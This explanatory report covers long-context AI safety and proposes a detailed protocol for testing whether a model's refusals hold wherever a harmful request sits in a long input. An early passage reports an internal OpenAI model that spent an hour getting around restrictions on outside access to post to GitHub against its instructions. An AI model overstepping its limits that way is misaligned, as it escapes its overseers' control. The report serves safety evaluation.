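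In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described new training on warning signs that emerge over the course of a conversation. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, a 50% improvement means that the earlier version responded safely in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 95%, because the test was deliberately difficult. OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations were or where the warning signs appeared.

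The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant. The notes restore safety information that ordinary compaction can remove from the context. They also let the model respond to warning signs that would otherwise be outside its context window, which training on longer examples can't do.

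OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that could work for very long periods. In one task, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

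OpenAI paused access to the model because its existing tests had missed this behavior. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI recommends that tests match the length of real use, but it gives no figures for how quickly its models forgot instructions or how much the training helped.

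### Is general long-context training enough?

One could argue that safety doesn't need its own long training data. If a model already recognizes a harmful request, getting better at using long text should help it act on that recognition when it replies. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, short versions of the right questions combined with general long data produced over 60% of the gain. Zhao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that safety depends on the same abilities as other tasks, such as understanding what the user wants and anticipating consequences. OpenAI's experience with long runs also supports this view, since teaching a model to remember instructions is closer to general training than to training it to refuse.

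But general training evidently leaves gaps. Models that retrieve well from long texts don't always refuse well, and the mixed effects of length on refusal that Hadeliya and colleagues found would be surprising if safety simply followed ability. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on long documents but still added examples to protect it against prompts containing long runs of bad behavior. A model that has learned to obey whatever is closest to the start of the context may need examples that break that pattern, however well it retrieves text.

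The evidence favors training on both general long data and some long safety data. A modest amount of safety data may be enough, since most of the improvement in Huang and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models came within 400 training steps, or 3,200 examples. The variety of layouts probably matters more than the number of examples, because thousands of long examples with the request always at the end would not train the model on requests that come first. *LongGuard* also calls for long safety data from real interactions, since text assembled by researchers may not reflect how harmful and harmless material mix in practice.

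No published experiment settles how much each kind of data contributes in a frontier model. A direct comparison would keep the safety questions and the amount of training the same and vary only the length of the surrounding text and the position of the request. It would also need harmless requests in the same layouts, because a model trained on long contexts that always end in a refusal could learn to treat length as a sign of harm.

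## How to test whether safety behavior holds at every position

To check whether a model refuses equally well at every position, a tester has to move a request through the context window and keep everything else the same. Most published tests change the length, the filler or the message boundaries along with the position, so a fall in refusals could have several causes. A protocol for harmful requests can separate these causes, and most of its steps also work for standing rules.

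### Cases and controls

The tester writes the cases first and doesn't change their wording afterward. Each case pairs a harmful request with a harmless one of similar length, subject and form, such as a request for a message that tricks a bank's customers and a request for one that warns them about such tricks. If the model also starts to refuse the harmless requests in some layout, its refusals there are partly indiscriminate.

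Harmless requests also show whether the model can still find and complete a task in that layout. Otherwise, a model that missed the harmful text can seem cautious. Chu and colleagues read the replies from Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker models that seemed safer with harmful text in the middle, and found that they had ignored the passage rather than refused. A tester can check understanding directly by asking at the end of the input what the user requested. This has to be a separate run, because referring back to the request could help the model notice the harm.

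The short control is the same request without filler. If a model answers a harmful request in the control, position isn't the cause. The control should be repeated because replies vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, and a single reply matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. With three replies per prompt, agreement rose to 95%. Two batches of the short control should therefore give nearly the same refusal rate, though the verdicts on some requests will probably differ.

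Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* uses another kind of control for logic questions, removing the evidence but keeping the input's format and length to reveal any general bias toward "yes" or "no". A test of refusals can do the same by replacing the harmful request with a neutral sentence. Any remaining refusals come from the layout or the filler, like GPT-4.1's refusals to copy out repeated words.

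### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can choose only two of length, depth and distance to the reply. With *a* tokens of filler before the request and *b* after it, the length is about a + b, the depth is a / (a + b) and the distance is b.

| Change | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler before the request | Distance to the reply | Length, depth, share of the input |
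| Add filler after the request | Token index | Length, depth, distance, share of the input |
| Move filler from after the request to before it | Length, share of the input | Depth, distance, token index |

Tests need to cover several input lengths because the position curve can change shape as inputs get longer. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found the strongest lost-in-the-middle effect in inputs that filled up to half of a model's window. In fuller windows, models did better the closer the relevant text was to the end. An input of 60,000 tokens fills 47% of a 128,000-token window but only 6% of a million-token one, so a report should give both the input's length and the share of the window it fills.

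To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, a tester has to keep the request's share of the input constant. *LongGuard* did this by filling the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage. A milder version uses one copy of the request in 30,000 tokens and two adjacent copies in 60,000. But repetition alone can improve performance. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues put a mathematics problem in the middle of an 8,000-token input twice instead of once, Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%. The tester should also try two copies in the 30,000-token input to measure the effect of repetition.

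The test should next vary message boundaries and roles. Laddha and colleagues kept each instruction's wording fixed and changed only how it was delivered, and the same approach works here. The document can go in the same message as the request, in a separate user message or in a tool result. The request should stay in a user message, because a model should not obey even a harmless instruction that an outsider planted in a tool result.

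Finally, the tester changes the filler. MiMo-v2-Flash almost always failed at 64,000 tokens when the target problem was in the middle of solved mathematics problems. When the filler was encyclopedia and news text, its accuracy was 2 points higher with the target problem in the middle than at the end, so a test that used only unrelated prose would not have revealed the failure.

For a standing rule, the fixed text is the rule and a later request that would break it. A permitted request replaces the harmless one, and a control without the rule shows how often the model would have behaved correctly anyway. The model's earlier replies must stay the same in every version, because otherwise the model's imitation of them could cause the difference.

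### A complete grid

Suppose a tester has 400 pairs of requests and puts 0, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of filler before each request and the same choice of amounts after it. This gives nine layouts, shown here with their approximate length and depth:

| Filler before the request | No filler after | 30,000 tokens after | 60,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short control | 30,000 tokens, 0% | 60,000 tokens, 0% |
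| 30,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens, 100% | 60,000 tokens, 50% | 90,000 tokens, 33% |
| 60,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens, 100% | 90,000 tokens, 67% | 120,000 tokens, 50% |

The distance from the request to the reply is constant within each column, and the request's token index is constant within each row. The three 60,000-token layouts place the request at the start, middle and end of the input. Each layout gets all 800 requests, harmful and harmless, except in the comprehension check, which uses 200.

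| Part of the test | Layouts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 9 | 7,200 |
| Short control, eight more times | 8 | 6,400 |
| Two other kinds of filler, at 60,000 tokens | 6 | 4,800 |
| Document in a separate user message or a tool result, at 60,000 tokens | 6 | 4,800 |
| Two copies of the request at the start or end, at 30,000 and 60,000 tokens | 4 | 3,200 |
| Question about what the user requested | 9 | 1,800 |
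| Worst layout and short control, with 400 new pairs | 2 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 29,800 |

Testing all nine layouts with three kinds of filler and three ways of delivering the document would take 64,800 runs, not counting controls. Changing one thing at a time takes fewer runs but can miss combinations, such as a tool result that has an effect only when its subject is close to the request's. The tester can add those combinations where the main grid shows an effect.

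Every run should use the same model version, provider and sampling settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how much replies vary, just to get steadier scores. A lower temperature can also change the model's average behavior.

### Four scores for several positions

Suppose two models refuse these percentages of harmful requests:

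| | Start | Middle | End | Average | Worst position | Spread | Refused at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 80 | 99 | 93 | 80 | 19 | 78–80 |
| Model B | 93 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 1 | 78–92 |

Both models average 93%, so the average doesn't show that Model A fails on a fifth of the requests in the middle. The worst-position score shows this failure, and the spread (the highest rate minus the lowest) measures how much the model's behavior varies by position.

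The last column gives the share of requests that the model refuses at every position. It is a range because it depends on whether the same requests fail at each position. LongSafety, which requires a safe reply in both orders, uses a two-position version of this score. The score falls as a tester adds positions, even if position has no effect. A model with an independent 98% chance of refusing each time will refuse all nine times in only 83% of cases. The right baseline is the same score computed over the nine runs of the short control.

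None of these scores shows which requests changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested the effect of putting 10,000 tokens of invented words before ordinary test questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one benchmark did not change, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 19.7 points more than chance would explain. Accuracy on other questions rose enough to offset the drop. The affected questions also differed from model to model, so a tester can't assume that the requests that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another.

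Refusals change in both directions too. On one set of image requests, Takehi and colleagues counted 264 that Claude Opus 4.7 refused only without tools and 124 that it refused only with them. With tools, the model refused 140 fewer requests overall, but the outcome changed for 388. Some of these would have changed between two identical runs, and the repeated short control also helps estimate how many.

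### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the short control and 90% in the middle of a document. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases needed to detect such a difference:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p₁ − p₂)²

σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same request. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

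If the tester uses different requests at each position, the outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and the test needs about 430 requests per position (N). Using the same requests at both positions makes the outcomes correlated, because some requests are riskier than others. With a correlation of 0.5, 226 requests are enough. The minimum is about 150, if the model never refuses a request in the middle that it answered in the short control. On real leaderboard data, Kotawala found that pairing requests this way reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15.

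Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Three of the five tools and formulas in the comparison give half the correct number if the user multiplies their output by 1 − ρ to account for pairing. In this example, the tester would get 106 requests instead of 226.

Testing eight layouts against the short control gives eight chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the eight tests raises the number of requests needed from 226 to about 370, which is why the grid uses 400 pairs. If the outcomes were uncorrelated, about 700 would be needed, so a small pilot should estimate the correlation first.

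The cases also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 40 harmful aims are not 400 independent cases, and neither are 400 requests inserted into the same document. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on a real benchmark. Adding requests helps more than collecting more replies to the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, collecting two replies per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it.

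Published tests are often much smaller than this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used 50 problems per layout, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points when accuracy is near 50%. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of AgentHarm, which has 44 tasks. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, has only 45 paired scenarios but reports the smallest detectable effect next to each result. With 45 pairs, a drop must be at least about 15 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, even if all the changes are in the same direction.

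Finding no significant difference doesn't show that safety behavior holds, because the test may have been too small to detect one. The tester should decide beforehand how large a drop in the rate of safe behavior is acceptable, such as 5 percentage points, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the true rate is 95% everywhere and the correlation between paired results is 0.5, about 120 requests give an 80% chance of showing this for one layout. The same chance of showing it for all eight layouts takes about 240 requests, assuming the comparisons are independent.

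### Checking the worst position on new cases

When a tester measures several positions, the lowest score is usually below the true rate at that position because of noise. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at each of ten positions, and a tester measures each position with 100 different requests. The lowest score will be about 91% on average, even though no position is worse than the others.

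*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that the top model on a leaderboard tends to look better than it is. It uses half of the tasks to choose the top model and the other half to score that model. Similarly, a position test can use one set of requests to find the worst position and another to measure it. The last part of the grid does this with 400 new pairs.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied worst-group scores for prompts and found two more problems that also apply to positions. First, dividing a fixed number of examples among more groups makes each group's score less certain. When they split the same test data into ten random groups, the number of significant improvements fell from 17 to zero, even though the effect size had not changed. The grid avoids this problem by running every request in every layout, but this takes more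 runs.

The worst group can also change after a fix. One prompt improved accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German was now the lowest. A developer who fixes a weakness in the middle of the context should therefore report the change at that position as well as the new worst score across positions.

### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

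A model that refuses fewer harmful requests at some position may be worse at telling them from harmless ones there, or it may be less likely to refuse requests of either kind. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. It assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when that amount exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of request, with the same width for both but a higher average for harmful requests.

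d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the refusal rate for harmful requests, F is the rate for harmless ones, and z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The threshold, c, is zero when it lies halfway between them and rises as the model refuses less readily.

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
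|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Suppose the top row is the short control. If the model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones in another layout, its sensitivity has barely changed. Nearly all of the difference is in the threshold, so an instruction to be more cautious might correct it. If the rates are 80% and 20%, the model has become much worse at telling the requests apart, and more caution wouldn't fix that but would make it refuse more harmless requests. A change in threshold is still a safety problem, because the model now answers 20% of harmful requests instead of 5%.

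Rates of 0% or 100% make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. After this correction, a perfect score gives a d′ of 4.7 with 50 requests of each kind and 5.6 with 200, so comparisons between positions need equal numbers of requests.

#### A study of system prompts

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 models. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt across eight priorities, such as answering or refusing, at three levels of clarity. The ten open models each received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests.

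The priority in the system prompt mainly affected the threshold (c). It accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors didn't explain, but only 8% of that variation in d′. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritized answering, and all 13 models had a higher c when answering was the priority. Clearer wording made models more ready to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

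The study used short requests and did not vary their position, so it can't show whether position also mainly affects the threshold. But it gives a reason to doubt that safety prompts that help in long contexts, such as those tested in LongSafety, make models better at recognizing harm.

The study gave its three leading models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 28 to 30 requests each to limit costs. Of the 28 requests that all models shared, eight were harmful. With so few harmful requests, one that a model always answers can lower its d′ by about 1 for one type of prompt. The three models' d′ values ranged from 2.88 to 4.08, too narrow a range to rank them reliably.

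The study also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a failure to refuse, even when the model asked about the user's intent or offered a safe alternative. A position test that uses the same measures should report these replies separately, because a model may give them more often in long conversations.

### What existing benchmarks control

Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked 11 long-context benchmarks and found that none controls task position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. Needle in a haystack and RULER vary position systematically, but they mainly test retrieval. BABILong and LongReason test reasoning, but position is secondary in both. InfiniteBench controls position in only some of its tasks. The other six, including LongBench and SCROLLS, don't control where the relevant text appears.

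LongReason compares placing a question before the background text with placing it after. This comparison can't reveal a problem in the middle of the context, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues recommend testing at least one position away from both ends.

The main results tables for four models that Chinese developers released in 2026 included none of seven long-context benchmarks, while coding and agent benchmarks filled 20 of 28 possible entries.

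That audit did not cover safety tests. Four of the most relevant ones each meet part of the protocol:

| Test | Placements | Results by position | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Request before or after a document | Combined into one score | No |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Task before or after padding | For task scores, but not refusals | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Harmful aim inside a book | For implied aims, in one model | Yes |
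| *LongGuard* | Passage at five depths | Yes | Yes |

None of the four papers reports how often a model refuses plainly stated harmful requests at the start, middle and end of the same long text, along with how often it refuses harmless requests in the same places. *LongGuard* comes closest because it varies length, position and filler and controls for dilution, but it tests safety classifiers, which only label text.

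### Synthetic filler and real sessions

Synthetic filler makes it easy to control length and position, but models may detect unrelated padding and discard it, as Sileo points out in *Logic Haystacks*. Sileo instead uses long texts of up to 2,048 sentences in a uniform style, where the distractors are hard to tell from the relevant sentences. A safety test could similarly hide a harmful request among many harmless ones that resemble it.

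Meaningless filler is still useful as a control. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang chose invented words because these contain almost no information that could affect an answer. They also tried random tokens, web pages and unrelated earlier conversations, and answers to individual questions were unstable with every type of filler.

Real sessions contain the mixture of roles, tool results and earlier replies that a deployed model encounters, but the tester can't choose where harmful requests appear in them. A user who asks for something harmful at turn 40 may have spent the previous 39 turns leading the model toward it, so a comparison with requests at turn 1 would mix the effect of position with the effect of the user's intent.

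A compromise is to record ordinary sessions and insert the test requests at chosen message boundaries. The recorded tool results and replies stay the same, so the tester can control how much text precedes each request. However, an inserted request may look out of place, and the model under test didn't write the earlier replies. Testing with both synthetic and recorded filler at the same lengths would show whether these differences matter.

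### Judge errors

With thousands of replies to label, most testers use a judge model, and its errors can imitate a position effect. Let s be the share of refusals that the judge recognizes and f the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals. If the true refusal rate is r, the judge will report

s × r + f × (1 − r)

With s at 95% and f at 5%, a true rate of 95% appears as 90.5%, and a true rate of 90% appears as 86%. The judge's errors shrink the difference only slightly, from 5 points to 4.5. But if the judge recognizes only 90% of refusals in long transcripts, a true rate of 95% appears there as 85.8%. The model then seems almost 5 points less safe in long transcripts, even though only the judge's accuracy has changed.

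The simplest protection is to show the judge the request and the reply but not the filler, so its task is the same for every layout. For agents, code can check the tool calls directly. If the judge needs the transcript, the tester should first measure whether adding it changes the verdicts on the same replies. Judges also sometimes give different verdicts on identical inputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) takes 5% as a typical rate of such changes for Claude and Gemini judges, and calculates that detecting an increase of 5 percentage points would require about 185 cases.

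A person should also label some replies from every layout, because an automated judge that agrees well with people overall may agree less at some positions or on some types of reply. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the judge's labels matched one human rater's on 72 of 105 replies. They matched on 18 of the 21 replies the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater called safe help. The judge saw only the replies, and some of the disagreements were hard to resolve without the requests.

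### Cost

The full grid would use roughly 1.3 billion input tokens per model, nearly all of them filler. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the input would cost about $1,300, plus the cost of the replies and the judge. The 6,400 extra runs of the short control add very little to the total because they contain no filler.

Agent tests cost more than single-reply tests because the model may process the whole context again at every step, so a task with ten tool calls could cost about ten times as much. Partly because of the expense, Hadeliya and colleagues stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens of padding. As a result, GPT-5's refusal rates with longer padding can't be compared with its results on harmless tasks at the same lengths.

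Because of the causal mask, software can process filler just once if it comes before the request, then reuse the result for every request. It has to reprocess filler that comes after the request each time. Sharing one text among all 400 pairs would make the cases less independent, but using 20 texts with 20 pairs each would still save much of the computation and show whether results depend on the text.

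A tester with a small budget could start with the short control and the three 60,000-token layouts, which take 3,200 runs and about 144 million tokens. Cutting layouts is better than cutting requests, since 50 requests in each of nine layouts would miss most 5-point drops. If the tester uses the results of each batch to decide whether to continue, the significance threshold has to be stricter, because each look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm.
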